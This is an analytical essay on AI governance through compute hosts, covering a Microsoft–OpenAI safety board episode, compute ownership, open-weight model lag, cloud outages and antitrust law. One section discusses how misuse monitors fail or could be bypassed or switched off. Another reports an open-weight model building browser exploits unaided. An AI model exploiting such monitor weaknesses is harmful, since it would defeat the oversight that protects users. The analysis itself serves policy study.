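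A host's financial stake can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If a sole host with a great deal of money at stake obeys only 85 percent of orders to stop, three less dependent hosts that each obey 95 percent are slightly more reliable, since all three will stop 86 percent of the time. If each obeys 99 percent, all three will stop 97 percent of the time. An exclusive contract makes a shut-off more reliable only if it doesn't make the host much more reluctant to stop.

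*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* warns that centralised control over compute could tempt officials to seek power and companies to capture their regulators. Its proposed safeguards include judicial review, whistleblower protection, public reports and a chance to comment on proposed rules. These are good protections against abuse by a government agency, but most have no equivalent when a private host makes the decision under a confidential contract.

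### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board offers a test of whether a host and a lab can supervise each other. Microsoft (2023) described the board in its submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had established its processes in 2021, well before any law required them. If a model reached a capability level the companies had defined, the board had to review it before its first release, or before either company built it into another product. The review included trying to find out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

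Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without the joint board's approval, according to an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings.

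Older reports support parts of this account. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the chatbot, known as Sydney, was in public testing in November 2022 and already showed the problems seen later. Microsoft launched it more widely in February 2023, and users soon found that long conversations could make it behave very strangely. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. According to Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, maintained that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release.

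If The New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI urged caution and its host, Microsoft, which had the model, the machines and a product to launch, ignored it. Supporters of concentration don't anticipate this kind of failure, because they expect a cautious host to restrain a reckless lab. OpenAI had no practical way to stop the test. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and largest backer, so OpenAI could hardly threaten to take its business elsewhere.

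The episode did little lasting harm. Microsoft controlled the whole service, so it did not have to persuade any other host when it limited conversations to five turns soon after the launch. That control helped it correct the mistake quickly once the public had noticed it, but the board's purpose was to catch such problems before they reached the public.

### Who owns AI compute, and where it is

Whether a regulator could supervise AI through a few hosts depends on how many companies have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google owns the most, with around 25 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of that share is its own TPUs.

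These estimates rely partly on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they don't cover every chip. The company that owns a machine may also not be the one that runs it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. A lab's host may therefore be renting chips from another company, and a regulator would have to follow both contracts to trace a chip.

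The remaining 29 percent matters more for running models than for training them. Few companies outside the top five could supply a frontier training run, but the chips to run a single copy of a model would be much easier to find. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs, so much capable hardware lies outside the contracts between labs and their hosts.

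AI compute is even more concentrated by country than by company. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centers in July 2026, three of them in China. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100 chips, roughly 27 percent of the world's total, although some are still under construction. Inspectors could visit that many sites and would see many of the places where a lab could train its next model, but they would miss most of the world's AI compute.

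The American share is an advantage for the US government and a problem for most other governments. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that a state can impose its rules on machines within its borders more easily than on machines abroad. They checked the locations that six large cloud providers offered in October 2023. Only the United States and the Netherlands had any with the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and most countries had no public cloud locations. China had more locations with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but mostly with older models. The study counted locations rather than chips, so it probably understated the American lead. Neither of Poland's two locations offered the chips in the study, so a Polish regulator would gain nothing from a concentrated market unless American companies or officials chose to cooperate.

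### Labs that own their machines

Oversight through a host depends on the host and the lab being different companies, but many of the largest developers are their own hosts. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each of five labs used in December 2025 with its account of who owns the chips.

| Lab | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
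| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents in the table, or 52 percent. The ranges are wide, and Meta also rents some capacity, so the true share could be well above or below half. Even so, a system that relied on outside hosts to report on labs would have missed a large part of frontier AI in 2025, and an exclusive deal for OpenAI or Anthropic would not have changed that.

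The share may grow as OpenAI and Anthropic seek more control over their hardware. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs are becoming hyperscalers.

So far, though, a lab's "own" data centre can involve several other companies. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf owns the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, which Anthropic pays for the space and for help with operations. A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows money to buy the TPUs that will go into Anthropic's dedicated data centres and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over that lease or have the TPUs sold.

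Several of these companies could interrupt Anthropic's work, but they would make poor supervisors. TeraWulf can see how much power a building uses. A lender cares whether Anthropic pays and has little reason to ask what its models do. Such companies probably know less about AI than a cloud provider does, and keep fewer records of how customers use it. If Anthropic moved out of Amazon's or Google's data centres, it would no longer have a host with a conflict of interest, but a regulator would lose its best-informed source outside the lab and would have to get the information from Anthropic or from outside assessors.

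The duties that Heim and colleagues propose would also cover a company's internal supply of compute, so Google's cloud division would have to report on Google's AI lab. That requirement would still have some value, because false reports would be illegal and employees could expose them, but the cloud division would lack the independence that made hosts attractive as overseers.

### Models that need nobody's permission

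Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can host it, and the developer can't revoke the copies. In the earlier calculation, 100 independent hosts that each obeyed an order to stop 95 percent of the time would all obey it less than 1 percent of the time. With an open-weight model, most people who had downloaded the weights would never receive the order.

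How much this weakens control over closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown daily since because no better open-weight model has appeared.

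Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons start from the public release of a closed model, and labs may have had equally good models privately for some time before that. A regulator that stopped a new frontier model on its release day could therefore expect an open-weight model of similar general ability within roughly two to six months, judging by the main releases Raschka examined.

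Open-weight models are already good enough to do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks on users who hadn't yet received them. The attacks worked on six recent versions and took about $1,000 each and no human help to build. The test took place offline, and the same approach failed against Chrome. But a criminal would not need an account with Anthropic, OpenAI or any of their hosts to repeat it.

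A delay of a few months can still be useful, because software companies could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model. Hosts would also keep some control over the most advanced systems as long as training them required enormous amounts of compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* makes this its main reply to the objection. The reply works for dangers that only the very best model poses, but not for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, because open-weight models will eventually reach that level too.

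Some hosts publish model weights themselves. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, and Raschka places it 177 days behind the frontier. Amazon can close a customer's Bedrock account, but it can't revoke copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

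## What goes wrong when everything depends on one provider?

The calculations in the last section assume that a lab can add or drop hosts freely, but real labs and their customers can't. OpenAI was apparently still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so, and the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude even though it already had contracts with three other labs. A second provider would have helped in some of the worst recent cloud outages, but not all.

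### What keeps a lab with its cloud provider

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so expensive or difficult that the customer stays. Egress fees, which cloud providers charge when customers move data out, are the best-known cause but probably the least important for a frontier lab. Several companies raised these fees as a concern when the FTC asked for comments on cloud computing in 2023. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, so if a provider charged 5 cents per gigabyte, copying it out would cost $100. Even moving 100 million gigabytes of training data and logs would cost only $5 million, which is about what Anthropic's contract with Amazon averages every four hours.

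Spending commitments bind a lab to its provider much more strongly, because the lab may still owe the money after it leaves. FTC staff add that a lab may have to stay with its cloud provider to receive the provider's next investment. A provider that offers money and chips together can also ask for a longer commitment than the lab would accept for the chips alone.

Software is another obstacle. Engineers program Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA and Amazon's through one called Neuron, and neither works with other companies' chips. To run its models on another maker's chips, a lab has to rewrite the code that gives instructions directly to the hardware.

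When FTC staff published their report in January 2025, labs could rent Amazon's and Google's own chips only from Amazon and Google, so leaving either cloud meant changing chips too. Google's TPUs are now going into data centers that other companies own. A lab large enough to negotiate that arrangement can leave Google's cloud and keep using Google's chips.

The FTC report's evidence on how long a move takes is thin. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Azure. In December 2020 someone at OpenAI labelled a change to its public code "move to azure", which FTC staff took as a sign that the migration was still going on. But the code belonged to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, so this may have been a late repair to an old project after the important systems had moved. On the other hand, OpenAI was far smaller then and would have much more to move today.

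During a chip shortage, a lab whose exclusive contract has ended may also find no other company with enough chips to rent. In late 2023, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the large clouds. One cloud provider complained in an internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its chips at steep discounts. Another document described how a provider had to turn away a growing number of startups because they wanted chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Market conditions caused the shortage, though large partnerships may have made it worse for everyone else.

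### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides the best evidence of how long a large customer needs to replace a frontier model. In February 2026, people familiar with the dispute estimated that the military would need at least three months, and perhaps twelve or more, to get an equally powerful model onto its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. The sources were anonymous, and any who were close to Anthropic had a reason to make the job sound difficult.

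But their list of tasks is plausible. Operators would have to change how they fed data into the model and reconsider how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude. They would then have to check that the replacement worked as the military expected. The Pentagon itself could hardly estimate the work because it didn't know how widely its staff used Claude. It was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

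The actual time fell between the two estimates. The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but on 11 September it was still moving its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after Hegseth announced the ban. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One of them was Palantir's Maven Smart System, where Claude sorted and analysed information.

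Military units could keep using Claude during those months while they replaced it. If a lab or host had cut off access overnight, the military would have had to do the same replacement work with no frontier model on its classified networks.

The Pentagon came to depend on Claude without an exclusive contract. It had signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, yet Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. A defence official told Defense One that one key reason was that Claude was the easiest model to install on AWS, which supplies the largest part of the military's cloud. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. The labs' cloud partnerships therefore influenced which model the military came to depend on. To switch quickly, the Pentagon would have needed a second model already installed and tested.

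### Five outages

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions. A region usually contains several availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from each other after a fire or a power cut. The table lists five large failures since October 2025.

| Failure | Cause | How long it lasted | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in Northern Virginia, 19–20 October 2025 | A software bug erased a database's network address | 14.5 hours | None named by AWS |
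| Azure worldwide, 29 October 2025 | A faulty configuration change | About 8 hours | Microsoft's Security Copilot |
| AWS in the UAE and Bahrain, from 1 March 2026 | Drone strikes | No end date published; Bahrain had a second disruption on 23 March | Possibly the US military's unclassified version of Claude |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | A cable fault, then wrongly set power controls | About 6 hours | None reported |
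| Microsoft 365 worldwide, from 12 November 2026 | A hidden software defect under heavy load | About a day for some customers | Copilot, and ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to Microsoft 365 |

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 failure to two copies of a program that kept network addresses up to date. One of the addresses belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One copy of the program ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an outdated one. The other copy then deleted the outdated list during a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but the systems that start new machines had built up a backlog and didn't fully recover until early afternoon.

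Machines that were already running stayed up. A lab could have kept serving a model if it needed no new machines and its account systems didn't use the broken database. A copy of the service in another AWS region would have avoided most of the remaining problems. But some AWS functions in other regions depended on Northern Virginia, so some customers in those regions couldn't sign in to manage their machines. A second provider would have avoided that problem too.

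A second provider would have been even more useful during the Azure failure nine days later. The faulty change affected a service that routes traffic for customers in every region, so moving to another Azure region wouldn't have helped much.

AWS said that Iranian drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three availability zones at once, so the standard plan of moving work to another zone nearby failed. Banking, payment and food-delivery services went down. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*,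 the US military runs its unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it.

A customer with a backup in an Amazon region outside the Gulf was about as well protected as one with a second provider. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that Amazon helped customers move to other regions after the second disruption in Bahrain. A second provider inside the Gulf would have been a worse choice, because Iran threatened data centres throughout the Gulf.

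Microsoft's failure in November 2026 was much more widespread. Users in 74 countries sent more than 140,000 reports to the website Downdetector (Stevenson, 2026, *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their email. The defect caused no trouble until planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers and North American demand had reached its daily peak. Overloaded servers then stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. The headline of *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) calls this a cascading failure. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) puts the downtime at just under a day for some customers, while *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages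 Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports more than 24 hours.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant went down during an Outlook and Teams outage that lasted more than 12 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported problems with the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*). Running either model on another cloud wouldn't have fixed its connector, because the customer's email and files were unavailable.

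Haranas also lists several Claude outages in August 2026, when Anthropic was already using multiple clouds. Extra clouds don't help if the fault is in the lab's own software, which runs on all of them.

Even when a second provider can help, it needs spare capacity. Suppose a lab divides its service equally among *n* hosts and one of them fails. The others can carry the full load only if the lab normally uses no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its total capacity. With two hosts it must keep half of its chips free, and with three hosts a third. The earlier estimate of less than an hour of downtime a year with two hosts assumed that either could carry the full load.

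Labs that buy expensive compute at short notice are unlikely to leave that many chips idle. They could free some by pausing their research, but customers would probably still notice slower answers and tighter usage limits.

### When the monitor fails

A failure of oversight can be harder to notice than an outage, because the model may keep running with nobody checking how people use it. Microsoft's November failure also affected Defender and Purview, which companies use to detect attacks and control how their staff handle data. A company that relied on those tools to supervise an AI model on another cloud could have lost that supervision while the model kept working.

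Engineers have to decide in advance whether a system will block every request or let every request through when its misuse filter breaks. Blocking them causes an outage, while letting them through leaves the model unsupervised. When one company runs the only filter, every customer has the same outage or loss of supervision at the same time.

A monitor that returns wrong results can do more damage than one that stops working. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October 2025 outage, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Another automatic check took healthy machines out of service because it tested them before their network connections were ready, and engineers had to switch off part of that automation to bring them back. A misuse monitor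 could fail in similar ways. If it were the only one, a bad update might cut off hospitals along with criminals, and the quickest repair might be to turn off monitoring for everyone.

A sole monitor would also be an attractive target for thieves. Anyone who broke into it could find up to a month of prompts from every customer whose traffic it stored, and might learn which requests its filters missed. If the logs were divided among several hosts, thieves would have more targets, but each break-in would expose less data.

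Commercial pressure can distort monitoring even without a fault or a crime. FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider tracked how often customers on its model platform used the provider's own models rather than other companies', and used the figures to make business decisions. An internal document from one of the companies in the study described the risk that cloud providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research. These findings are about competition rather than safety, but a lab that fears copying has a good reason to show its host as little as possible, which makes the host less able to supervise the lab's work.

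Government pressure creates the most serious problem for supporters of a single host. They value a regulator's ability to stop a dangerous model with one phone call, but an official could also punish a critic or read an opponent's prompts with one call. Hegseth's ban unsettled Anthropic's customers even though it had no legal basis. With several hosts, an official has to persuade more companies, and any one of them might refuse, sue or tell the press.

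Those obstacles would also delay a justified order, and the delay matters most when even one running copy is dangerous. For ordinary misuse, a second company that can question an order seems more valuable than speed.

### Depending on American providers

Other countries worry that the United States could use its cloud companies against them. The largest providers are American, so a foreign hospital or ministry that rents from them depends partly on US government decisions. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company stores abroad. Sanctions can also bar American companies from serving particular people. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

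The Pentagon's experience makes the worry more convincing. It needed seven months to replace Anthropic, even though it could still use Claude during the handover and three other American labs were ready to supply models. A foreign government under US sanctions might lose access to all four labs at once.

American providers reply that they would resist such an order. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge any government's demand that it suspend cloud services in Europe. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft lost in court. Microsoft earns a lot in Europe, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep those promises.

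Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon in 17 days, so going to court can work, but a hospital can't go that long without its systems. The backup code would help a European company run Microsoft's cloud software, but running a frontier model also requires the lab's weights and a large number of chips.

Some governments want American providers to build data centres on their territory. This makes it easier for them to inspect the machines and enforce local law, but it doesn't change who owns the company. It can also expose the host country to American conflicts. During its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's buildings in the UAE and Bahrain, and both countries lost cloud services.

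A government can keep a somewhat less capable open-weight model on its own machines as a reserve that no foreign company could withdraw.

### What ending exclusivity would fix

After one of this year's outages, Corey Kirkendoll, who runs an IT company in Texas, gave the usual advice to "never let a single vendor become a single point of failure" (Millward, 2026, in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. The table suggests that ending exclusive contracts, which seems an obvious way to follow this advice, would remove only some of the danger.

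| Failure | Would another region of the same cloud help? | Would the same model on another cloud help? | Would another lab's model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, on another cloud |
| Azure, October 2025 | Not much | Yes | Yes, on another cloud |
| Drone strikes, March 2026 | Yes, outside the Gulf | Yes, outside the Gulf | Yes, outside the Gulf |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No | Not with email and files | Not with email and files |
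| The Pentagon's ban on Claude | No | No | Yes, after about seven months |
| A fault in the lab's own software | No | No | Yes |

An exclusive contract rules out only one of these remedies, running the same model on another cloud. That would have helped most in the two outages of October 2025. After the drone strikes, customers could get similar protection from the same provider in another part of the world. The Pentagon needed a different lab's model, and no contract between Anthropic and a cloud provider prevented it from buying one.

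Two cloud providers may also share weaknesses that their customers don't realise they share. If both use Nvidia's chips, a serious flaw in Nvidia's CUDA software could affect both. A lab can reduce that risk by using chips from several makers, as Anthropic does. The two providers may have data centres in the same area, where a single attack or power failure could disable both.

Companies can easily overlook their dependence on network providers. Haranas describes a six-hour outage in February 2026 at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many other companies. A clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses before engineers stopped it. Some customers may not have realised that Cloudflare was the cause. A company that rented machines from two clouds but reached both through the withdrawn addresses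 could have lost contact with both.

Contracts rarely reveal such connections. An organization can find them more reliably by rehearsing a switch, turning off one provider on a quiet day and seeing what else stops. The Pentagon would also have learned from a rehearsal which of its systems contained Claude before it had to remove them all.

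## Is frontier compute an essential facility in law?

A company that loses access to its only compute provider might ask a court to order the provider to take it back. Companies are normally free to choose their customers, but competition law makes an exception for an essential facility, an input that rivals cannot do without or duplicate. Frontier compute probably doesn't qualify at present, because several companies rent it out and US courts have made the exception very narrow. The law on exclusive dealing, which covers agreements that stop one party from trading with the other's rivals, better suits the contracts between labs and cloud providers. It also lets a provider turn away a dangerous customer, which a duty to share might not always allow.

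### From railway bridges to telephone lines

The US doctrine goes back to *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railway companies gained control of every crossing over the Mississippi at St. Louis by acquiring two bridges and a ferry company. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) recounts that the government wanted the Supreme Court to break up the group. The Court instead told the group to let competing railways use the crossings on fair terms, and left a break-up as the fallback if the companies couldn't agree.

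*Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977) was the first court decision to use the name "essential facility". The operator of Washington's football stadium had an exclusive contract with one team, which kept competing teams out of the city. The appeals court held that a duty to share arises when duplicating a facility would be economically infeasible and denying its use "inflicts a severe handicap on potential market entrants". The duty does not apply where sharing would be impractical or would prevent the owner from serving its own customers properly. Of the older cases, this one most resembles an exclusive compute deal, because a contract kept the newcomers out.

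In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the telephone company MCI needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T refused to connect it. The appeals court set out four elements that a claim must meet:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

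The essential facilities doctrine protects competitors, not customers in general. A hospital that lost access to a frontier model would have no claim under it, however badly it needed the model, unless it competed with the provider.

### How *Trinko* narrowed the duty

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm complained that Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and declined to recognise the essential facilities doctrine. Hovenkamp (2022) explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that the Court left the duty to deal with rivals in place but signalled to lower courts that they should almost never impose it. In response, most appeals courts demanded proof that plaintiffs can hardly ever supply.

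The Court also suggested that the doctrine is least suitable where a regulator can already order access. If Congress gave an agency the power to order access to compute, a lab would probably find it harder to win that access through an antitrust suit.

Plaintiffs have relied mainly on an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Aspen Skiing* (1985). Two ski companies had sold a joint pass for years until the larger one withdrew and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. Its willingness to give up a profitable arrangement suggested that it cared more about weakening the rival than about making money. Since then, US law has been harder on a company that stops serving a rival than on one that never started. This is awkward for oversight, because a host usually discovers misuse only after accepting the customer.

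Courts still disagree about how much else survived *Trinko*. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) quotes a 2020 appeals ruling that rejected Comcast's claim that duty-to-deal cases "bit the dust" after that decision. In January 2026 another appeals court, in *AliveCor v. Apple*, appeared to treat essential facilities as a separate exception. AliveCor's software had used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch until Apple changed its algorithm, stopped sharing the old data and added a competing feature, but AliveCor still lost the case. In *Antitrust Antidote*, Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues find even the court's recognition of the exception troubling, citing the view that people who call a technology essential tend to underestimate how well a determined rival can work around it.

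A December 2025 ruling is closer to the question of frontier compute. The plaintiff sold a service that sped up internet traffic for websites hosted by the world's largest cloud company, evidently AWS. It alleged that AWS had blocked the service's connections and steered the plaintiff's biggest customer, the maker of Fortnite, towards AWS's own product. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* reports that the judge accepted the comparison with *Aspen Skiing* but dismissed the antitrust claims, with permission to amend them. The company's 40 percent share of the cloud market in 2022 was too small to support the claims because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that other clouds couldn't expand.

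### The European test and Android Auto

The EU's test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share such a network only if access is indispensable to the rival and a refusal would eliminate all effective competition from that rival. The company can still refuse if it has an objective justification.

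Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), an input isn't normally indispensable if a rival can get a substitute, even a less advantageous one. The courts apply such a strict test because companies would have less reason to build valuable facilities if they had to share them, and rivals would have less reason to build their own.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited *Bronner* in a case about JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel that helped drivers of electric cars find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal like this can be unlawful even when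 the platform isn't indispensable, if the dominant company built the platform for others to use and access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

The authority still has to show that the refusal was capable of harming competition, but it doesn't have to show that the rival failed. Google could have broken the law even if JuicePass had grown without Android Auto, because the app might have grown faster with it. Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, denies that the ruling narrowed *Bronner*. He thinks *Bronner* was always the exception and that the ruling surprised only people who had read *Bronner* too broadly. He works in the Commission's legal service but was giving his personal opinion.

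Azure, Bedrock and the labs' own APIs exist for other companies to use, so a claim against one of their providers in Europe would probably depend less on whether access was indispensable than on whether the provider was dominant. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) notes that dominance is generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share, though still possible.

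### Three candidates

The table applies the four *MCI* elements, then the European question, to three things a rival might want a court to order access to.

| | Large-scale cloud compute | API access to a leading model | Chips that only one cloud offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a monopolist control it? | No, several companies rent it out | No, three labs have most of the business market | Only if one make of chip counts as a market |
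| Is it too hard to duplicate? | Hard to build, but available elsewhere | Very expensive, but comparable models exist | Hard to copy, but other chips do the same work |
| Do owners deny rivals access? | Rarely, though shortages are common | Sometimes | They may rent the chips out but not sell them |
| Could the owner feasibly share it? | Only with spare chips | Usually | Renting yes, selling only with enough production |
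| Likely result in the US | Fails on the first two elements | Fails on the first two elements | Fails on the first two elements |
| Did the owner build it for others to use? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Likely result in the EU | Fails unless one cloud is dominant | Fails unless one lab is dominant, but comes closest | Weak, because substitutes exist |

Frontier compute is not an essential facility, because a lab can turn to another host. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found that the largest clouds seemed to have an even larger share of AI developers' business than of the cloud market in general, but thought that smaller hosts could grow as labs spent more of their compute on running models. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and its conclusions suit them. But events have borne out the point about smaller hosts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft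 together account for less than a third of the compute and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for.

High concentration among a few cloud providers doesn't make any of them a monopolist. EU law can treat several companies as collectively dominant, but only if they are linked by contracts or other ties, or if they tacitly coordinate. Cloud providers that compete for the same labs by offering chips, money and discounts don't obviously fit that description.

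Compute also fits the fourth element poorly. *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer* (Nachbar, 2023) discusses a theory of infrastructure that favours sharing resources many people can use at once. AT&T could connect MCI's callers without taking lines away from anyone else, at least until the lines were full. But a chip training one lab's model can't train another's at the same time. In a shortage, a court that ordered a cloud provider to serve one lab would also be deciding whose work had to wait.

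API access comes closest to qualifying as an essential facility, mainly because labs do refuse rivals. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, a ban that could cover a coding or legal app as well as a rival model. Google and OpenAI also forbid customers to develop competing models. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Sharing would usually be feasible too, because one more customer uses only a small part of a lab's capacity.

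The difficulty is again the number of alternatives. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, according to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. An app developer that loses Claude can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an open-weight model. Anthropic's share is just high enough to make dominance under European law plausible, but a court would want to know its share of a properly defined market and whether that share would last, given that OpenAI led in business spending only a couple of years earlier.

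For chips, the rival would first have to persuade a court that a single company's chip is a market by itself. US courts accept a market in one brand's add-ons only under tight conditions, including that buyers generally didn't know about the restriction when they made their original purchase. A lab that signs a billion-dollar contract for Amazon's Trainium chips presumably knows that only Amazon supplies them. The *Bronner* test is no easier to meet, since Nvidia's chips would count as a substitute even if they cost more.

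The protein bar maker David won a similar case in February 2026. It had bought the only producer of a plant-based fat alternative, and other food companies that could no longer buy the ingredient sued. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that a New York court dismissed their claims because they hadn't defined a market in which competition had suffered. A cloud company that wanted Trainium chips would likewise have to show that competition between clouds had suffered, not only that Amazon had kept a good chip for itself.

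### The scholars' dispute

Guggenberger wants courts to revive the essential facilities doctrine against online platforms that control access to a market. His main opponents argue that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service, and rival labs can supply the model at a cost of $40. A company with a monopoly on compute could charge the labs $60 for it and take the whole profit without excluding anyone. If it shut the labs out and supplied the model itself at the same cost, it would still make $60. It would make less if its own model cost more to supply, so on this view it has no reason to refuse to sell compute to the labs.

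Guggenberger replies that lawyers have turned an exception into a rule. The argument fails, for example, if the customer might one day threaten the monopoly. A lab that grows large enough can set up its own data centres, as Anthropic is doing, so a dominant host could gain by weakening the lab early. Guggenberger discloses that he has advised parties whose interests conflict with those of Google, Amazon and others.

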